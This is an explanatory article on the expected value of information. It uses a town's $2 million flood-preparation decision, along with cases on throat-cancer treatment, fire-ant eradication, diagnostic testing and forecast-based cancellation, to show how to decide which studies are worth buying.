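Before committing $2 million, the town could pay hydrologists to re-examine the flood record, surveyors to work out which streets the water would reach, or engineers to test the barriers. The town can't use its margins to choose among these studies, because all three margins are 50%.

A study is worth buying only if its findings could change the decision. If the town would prepare no matter what the surveyors found, their survey would save it nothing. The value of information is the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the average saving when it does.

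### Calculating the value of information

Suppose the town's advisers reduce each uncertainty to two possibilities. The chance of a flood over the decade is either 2% or 18%, depending on whether the old flood record still applies, and the hydrologists consider these equally likely. The recovery share is either 30% or 50%, also equally likely. A serious flood would cost $280 million on average if the water can reach the industrial estate and $40 million if it can't, and the surveyors think there is a 25% chance that it can.

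The averages are still 10%, 40% and $100 million. If the three uncertainties are independent, preparing still has an expected net benefit of $2 million, and the town should prepare if it learns nothing more.

If it learned that the chance of a flood was 2%, the expected loss avoided would be only 0.02 × 0.40 × $100 million, or $0.8 million. The town would drop the plan and save $1.2 million. If the chance was 18%, the town would prepare, as it was going to do anyway. Learning the probability is therefore worth 50% of $1.2 million, or $0.6 million. The same calculation gives the other values:

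| What the town learns | Finding that reverses the decision | Chance of that finding | Average saving | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 50% | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Recovery share | None | 0% | None | $0 |
| Size of loss | $40 million | 75% | $0.4 million | $0.3 million |
| All three | Three of the eight combinations | 44% | $1.5 million | $0.65 million |

Research on the size of the loss is more likely to reverse the decision than research on the probability, but it is worth only half as much. Preparing would be a small mistake if the loss were $40 million, which is just below the break-even value of $50 million. The mistake would be three times as large if the probability were 2%, because that is far below the break-even value of 5%.

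In general, let B be the expected loss avoided if the town knew the true value of every input, and let E stand for the average over everything the town now considers possible. The value of perfect information is

E[max(B − C, 0)] − max(E[B] − C, 0).

The first term is the average net benefit if the town could learn B before deciding. It would receive B − C when that was positive and otherwise do nothing. The second term is the net benefit of deciding now. The formula gives $2.65 million − $2 million, or $0.65 million.

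The version for a single input, x, is

E[max(E[B | x] − C, 0)] − max(E[B] − C, 0),

where E[B | x] is the average of B once the town knows x but is still uncertain about everything else. For the probability, this is 50% of $5.2 million plus 50% of zero, minus $2 million, which is again $0.6 million.

The three separate values add up to $0.9 million, more than the $0.65 million for learning everything, because knowing the probability and knowing the loss would often save the town from the same mistake. Once the town knew the probability, learning the loss would be worth only another $30,000. Learning the recovery share alone is worth nothing, but it would be worth $20,000 to a town that already knew the other two. For example, if the chance of a flood was 2% and the loss was $280 million, the town should prepare if the recovery share is 50% but not if it is 30%.

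An input can be more valuable to study when it depends on another input. In the earlier example with a wet and a dry climate scenario, learning that the chance of a flood was 5% would also reveal that the loss was only $60 million, and this information would be worth $0.4 million. If the two inputs were independent, learning the probability would be worth nothing, because 5% is the break-even value.

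With only eight combinations, the town can do all this by hand. For larger models, analysts usually start from a simulation that draws thousands of values for every input. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2017) describe one method in *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*. The analyst sorts the runs by the input of interest, divides them into groups, picks the option with the best average in each group, and then averages across the groups. The analyst has to choose the number of groups carefully, because a single group gives an answer of zero and one run per group gives the value of learning every input at once. Heath and colleagues prefer to fit a smooth curve to the runs, much as Pieters and colleagues did to find their thresholds for typhoid vaccination.

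### What perfect information includes

None of the town's studies would reveal whether a flood is coming. Early writers on the subject called such knowledge a "crystal ball" or "clairvoyance", according to *The value of perfect information for the problem* (Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano, 2024). Knowing would be worth $1.8 million to the town, because it would have a 90% chance of saving its $2 million. But hydrologists can only improve the estimate of the chance of a flood, so the calculation should include only uncertainty that research could reduce. If an analyst mistook the differences between individual floods for uncertainty about the average loss, a damage survey would look more valuable than it is.

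No real study is perfect, so the value of perfect information is an upper limit on what the town should pay for one. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano argue that even this limit can be too high when a decision will be made only once. In their textbook example, a company can sell a piece of land for $90,000 or spend $100,000 drilling it for oil, with a one in four chance of finding oil worth $800,000. Drilling has an expected profit of $100,000, slightly more than the company would get by selling.

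With a perfect survey, the company could drill if there was oil and sell if there wasn't. Its expected profit would be $242,500, which is $142,500 more than without the survey. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano doubt that a sensible manager would pay $142,500 for the survey, since drilling would reveal whether there was oil for $100,000. They set the limit at $90,000, so that the sale would cover the cost of the survey even if the land was dry.

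This objection is weaker than it looks, because a company that drills a dry hole can no longer sell the land. A company that paid $142,500 for the survey would make $557,500 if there was oil and lose $52,500 if there wasn't. If it drilled without a survey, it would make $700,000 or lose $100,000. The average profit is the same, but the survey reduces the largest possible loss, so a company willing to drill has no reason to refuse the survey at that price. The lower limit suits a company that cannot afford any loss, but such a company would have sold the land rather than drilled.

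### Why the nearest threshold can be the wrong one to study

Analysts often choose what to study by looking for the estimate that is closest to its threshold, or the one most likely to be on the wrong side of it. For the town, the second method would pick the size of loss. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, object that both methods account only for the chance that the decision will change, and not for how much the change would be worth. After reworking three published medical decisions, they concluded that the gain from changing is often small, so these methods can make a decision look much more sensitive to its inputs than it is.

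A year later, Felli and Hazen worked through another case, the treatment of a throat cancer, in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999). The original analysts had compared surgery, radiation and combinations of the two. Surgery followed by radiation came out best, with an average of 108 additional weeks of survival, adjusted for quality of life. The analysts then varied their inputs to see when another treatment would become better. They called the decision quite sensitive to the extra benefit of combining the treatments, and somewhat sensitive to four other inputs: the risk of dying in surgery, the chance of disease-free survival after surgery, and the quality of life after each treatment.

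Felli and Hazen gave each input a probability distribution, based on the ranges the original analysts considered plausible, and calculated how much the average patient would gain if its true value were known. Knowing every input would gain about six weeks, but knowing any one of the five "sensitive" inputs would gain less than 1.3 weeks. The most valuable single input to know was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which was not among the five.

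The five small values are good evidence that closeness to a threshold can exaggerate an input's importance. The missed input is weaker evidence against the method, because it is not on Felli and Hazen's list of the inputs the original analysts varied, and those analysts could not have found it by any method without testing it. Felli and Hazen's values also depend on distributions they had to construct partly from informal comments in the original article.

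They leave the decision maker to judge whether a gain of about a week is worth pursuing, which depends partly on how many people would benefit. If research gained each patient one week and 1,000 patients later faced the same choice, the total would be about 19 years of healthy life. At the £30,000 a year that Siddiqui and Edmunds used for antiviral drugs, that would justify spending up to about £580,000 on the research. Similarly, a trial of flood barriers could be a waste of money for one town but worthwhile for fifty towns that planned to buy the same barriers.

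### A small chance of a large mistake

Information can be worth buying even when the decision looks obvious. Red imported fire ants, an invasive stinging species, were first found in Australia in 2001, near the Port of Brisbane (Watson and Campbell 2026, *Red Imported Fire Ants and Australian households*). The economist Michael Ward estimated how much it would be worth to know the benefits of eradicating them before deciding whether to try. His slides, *Value of information in risk-return analysis*, give the calculation, and he and Kompas developed the case further in *The value of information in biosecurity risk-benefit assessment* (2010).

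Ward put the cost of eradication at $250 million and the expected benefit at about $3 billion. He calculated only a 0.07% chance that the benefit would be less than the cost. In those cases the benefit would average about 80% of the cost, for a loss of $50 million. Perfect information was therefore worth 0.0007 × $50 million, or $35,000. That is a tiny fraction of the programme's cost, but it could pay for a small study.

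Doubling the cost to $500 million would raise the value of information to $800,000, about 23 times as much. The chance of a mistake would still be less than 1%, but the average loss from one would double to $100 million.

Two general results explain this pattern. Information is worth most when the expected benefit equals the cost, because the decision is then most finely balanced. It is also worth more when the possible benefits are more spread out around the same average. Ward illustrates the first result with a smaller programme that has an expected benefit of $30 million. If it cost $15 million, the government would go ahead, and information would be worth $650,000. If it cost $60 million, the government would do nothing, but information would still be worth $490,000 because the programme might turn out to be worthwhile.

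Ward also uses these results to find an upper limit that requires no probabilities. If the benefit must lie between Bmin and Bmax, the value of information cannot be more than

(Bmax − C)(C − Bmin)/(Bmax − Bmin).

This is the value in the most uncertain case, in which the benefit is at one end of the range or the other and averages exactly C. The town's least and most favourable values from earlier put the benefit between $420,000 and $14.3 million, so the limit is about $1.4 million. If the town is also confident that the average is $4 million, the limit falls to about $1.2 million. The town could turn down a research programme that costs more than the limit without estimating any probabilities.

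The fire-ant calculation also shows that the value of information depends heavily on which uncertainties an analyst includes. Ward held the cost fixed, but it turned out much higher. AAP's *Australia warned to wage all out war on fire ant menace* reports that Australian governments have committed $1.28 billion to eradication up to 2027. A review cited in AAP's *Millions to eradicate fire ant devastating super pest* put the full cost at $200 million to $300 million a year for a decade, or $2 billion to $3 billion in total. If the expected benefit were still $3 billion, the decision would be close to break-even. Scaling up Ward's smaller example suggests that information would then be worth at least $65 million, rather than $35,000.

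Ranges that are too narrow have the same effect. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* argues that people tend to be overconfident and neglect possible surprises, which can make information look much less valuable than it is. If the chance that eradication would not pay had been 7% instead of 0.07%, with the same average loss, information would have been worth $3.5 million.

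Sometimes the most useful research is to re-examine the model. A government-commissioned analysis published in 2021 made eradicating fire ants look only marginally worthwhile. The Australia Institute's *Red imported fire ants* points out that the analysis covered only 15 years and calculates, without new field data, that a longer period would raise the benefits to between $3 and $9 for every dollar spent.

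Ward's figures cover uncertainty about the total benefit, so they don't show what the government should study. In *Value of information analysis as a decision support tool for biosecurity*, Runge, Rout and colleagues (2017) separately estimated the value to eradication managers of learning how far the ants had spread, how reliably remote sensing detected them and how well poisoned bait worked. Each corresponds to a different research project.

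### Studies that can be wrong

A study can be fairly accurate and still be worth nothing. Suppose the true chance of a flood is either 2% or 18%, and the town's hydrologists would identify the right figure four times out of five. If they reported 2%, there would still be a 20% chance that the right figure was 18%. The average chance of a flood would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 18%, or 5.2%, which is above the 5% threshold. The town would prepare whatever they reported, so it should not pay for their work.

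If the hydrologists were right 90% of the time, a report of 2% would reduce the average to 3.6%. The town would then drop its plan and save $560,000. There is a 50% chance of such a report, so the study would be worth $280,000, a little less than half the value of perfect information. The hydrologists have to be right more than 81% of the time for their study to be worth anything.

Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing threshold", the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment threshold", it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile only between the two thresholds.

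*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter for clinicians, describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease that is abnormal in about 70% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it. A man with typical angina, chest pain closely linked to exertion, has about a 90% chance of having the disease. An abnormal result would raise this to 98%, and a normal one would lower it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment even at 76%, so the test would not change their decision.

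The two thresholds depend on the accuracy of the test, any harm it causes, and the benefits and harms of treatment. Let G be how much treatment helps a sick patient, H how much it harms a healthy one, and T the harm or cost of the test, all in the same units. Let a be the share of sick patients with an abnormal result, and f the share of healthy patients with one. If the doctor treats only patients with an abnormal result, testing is better than doing nothing when the probability of disease is above

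(fH + T)/(aG + fH),

and better than treating everyone when it is below

[(1 − f)H − T]/[(1 − a)G + (1 − f)H].

Suppose that treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a healthy one. A doctor with no test should then treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. If a test as accurate as the exercise test were free and harmless, it would be worth doing for patients whose probability of disease was between 2.3% and 24%. If the test did a tenth as much harm as treating a healthy patient, the range would shrink to between 3.9% and 21%. If it did half as much harm as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should never use it, because its value would be slightly less than its harm even for a patient with a 10% chance of disease, for whom it would be most useful.

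### Deciding now or waiting

Research also takes time, and delaying preparation may make it more expensive or leave people unprotected in the meantime. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the cost-loss model to the choice between acting now and waiting for better information. In their example, the organiser of an outdoor event planned for Saturday can cancel on Thursday, or wait for Friday's better forecast and risk paying a higher cancellation fee.

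Let C₂ be the cost of cancelling on Thursday, C₁ the cost of cancelling on Friday, and L the loss if the event goes ahead in bad weather. On Thursday, the organiser needs to know two probabilities. The first, u, is the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to justify cancelling. The second, w, is the chance of bad weather on Saturday if Friday's forecast is not that bad. Cancelling on Thursday is the better choice when

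C₂ < uC₁ + (1 − u)wL.

The right-hand side is the expected cost of waiting. Suppose that cancelling costs $5,000 on Thursday and $10,000 on Friday, and that bad weather would cost $100,000. In one case that Jewson and colleagues simulated, u was 35% and w was 5%. Waiting would cost an average of $6,750 ($3,500 + $3,250), so the organiser should cancel on Thursday. In another case, u was 19% and w was 3%. Waiting would cost an average of $4,330, so it was the better choice, even though Friday's forecast was bad and the organiser had to pay the higher fee.

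With these costs, the rule cost an average of about $1,970 over 2,500 simulated events. Never cancelling would have cost $5,280 on average, and always cancelling on Thursday would have cost $5,000. The rule also beat three more sensible strategies: always waiting for Friday's forecast, always making the final decision on Thursday, and applying the ordinary cost-loss rule, which ignores the value of waiting, on both days.

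In this simulation, Thursday's forecast typically had twice the error of Friday's. Real forecasts improve less from one day to the next. When Jewson and colleagues first tried the rule on temperature forecasts for Stockholm, the results were inconclusive, and they suggested this was partly because the one-day and two-day forecasts were almost equally accurate. They then compared forecasts made 108 and 36 hours ahead, a wide gap chosen to make any benefit easier to see. The rule usually gave the best results over 2,760 summer days, although applying the ordinary rule twice sometimes did better when late cancellation was expensive. *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2021) also reports better decisions in most settings. Waiting is therefore hard to justify unless the next forecast is likely to be considerably better.

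The town can make the same comparison. Suppose a free study would reveal the true chance of a flood after one year, and floods are equally likely in every year of the decade. If the town waits and the answer is 18%, it will prepare, but it will have lost a tenth of the $7.2 million of protection. This has a 50% chance of happening, so the delay costs $360,000 on average. Learning the probability is worth $600,000, so waiting is better by $240,000. A two-year study would cost an average of $720,000 in lost protection, so it would not be worth waiting for. If the hydrologists were right only 90% of the time, even a one-year delay would cost more than their findings were worth.

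The town may be able to act and learn at the same time. *Learning-by-catching* makes this point about invasive species such as the brown treesnake. When managers do not know how many animals there are, trapping them reduces the population and provides evidence about its size. The town could buy barriers for the lowest stretch of the river first and find out how quickly its crews put them up before buying the rest. It could also build a wall that engineers can raise later, though Jewson and colleagues note that such flexibility is likely to cost more.

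### Choosing what to study

A town with several possible studies can work through them in this order:

1. List every serious option, and check whether any plausible combination of inputs would change which one is best. If none would, decide now.
2. If there are only two options, calculate Ward's upper limit and reject any study that costs more.
3. Give each uncertain input a range with probabilities, leaving room for surprises, and calculate what it would be worth to know each input alone and all of them together.
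4. For the most valuable inputs, find out how accurate a real study would be, what it would cost and how long it would take. Rank the studies by their value after subtracting the cost of the work and of any delay.
5. Buy the best study, update the estimates and calculate the values again. Check combinations of studies too, because two can be worthwhile together when neither is worthwhile alone.
6. When no study or combination is worth its cost, choose the option with the highest expected value.

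The first step matters because a new option can change which information is useful. So far, the town could only buy the barriers or do nothing. Suppose it can also buy the $500,000 flood warning system, which everyone agrees would recover 20% of the loss. If the barriers would recover only 30%, the warning system would be the better purchase by $0.5 million. Learning the barriers' recovery share was worth nothing before, but is now worth $250,000.

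Three studies are available, and none would delay the decision:

| Study | Value of perfect information | Value of this study | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood probability (right 90% of the time) | $600,000 | $390,000 | $200,000 | $190,000 |
| Recovery share (conclusive) | $250,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Size of loss (conclusive) | $525,000 | $525,000 | $50,000 | $475,000 |

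The probability is still the most valuable input to know, but the town should start with the damage survey, which is cheaper and more reliable. If the water can reach the industrial estate, the town should buy the full $2 million preparation; otherwise, it should buy the warning system. Either way, the other two studies, alone or together, would then cost more than they were worth.
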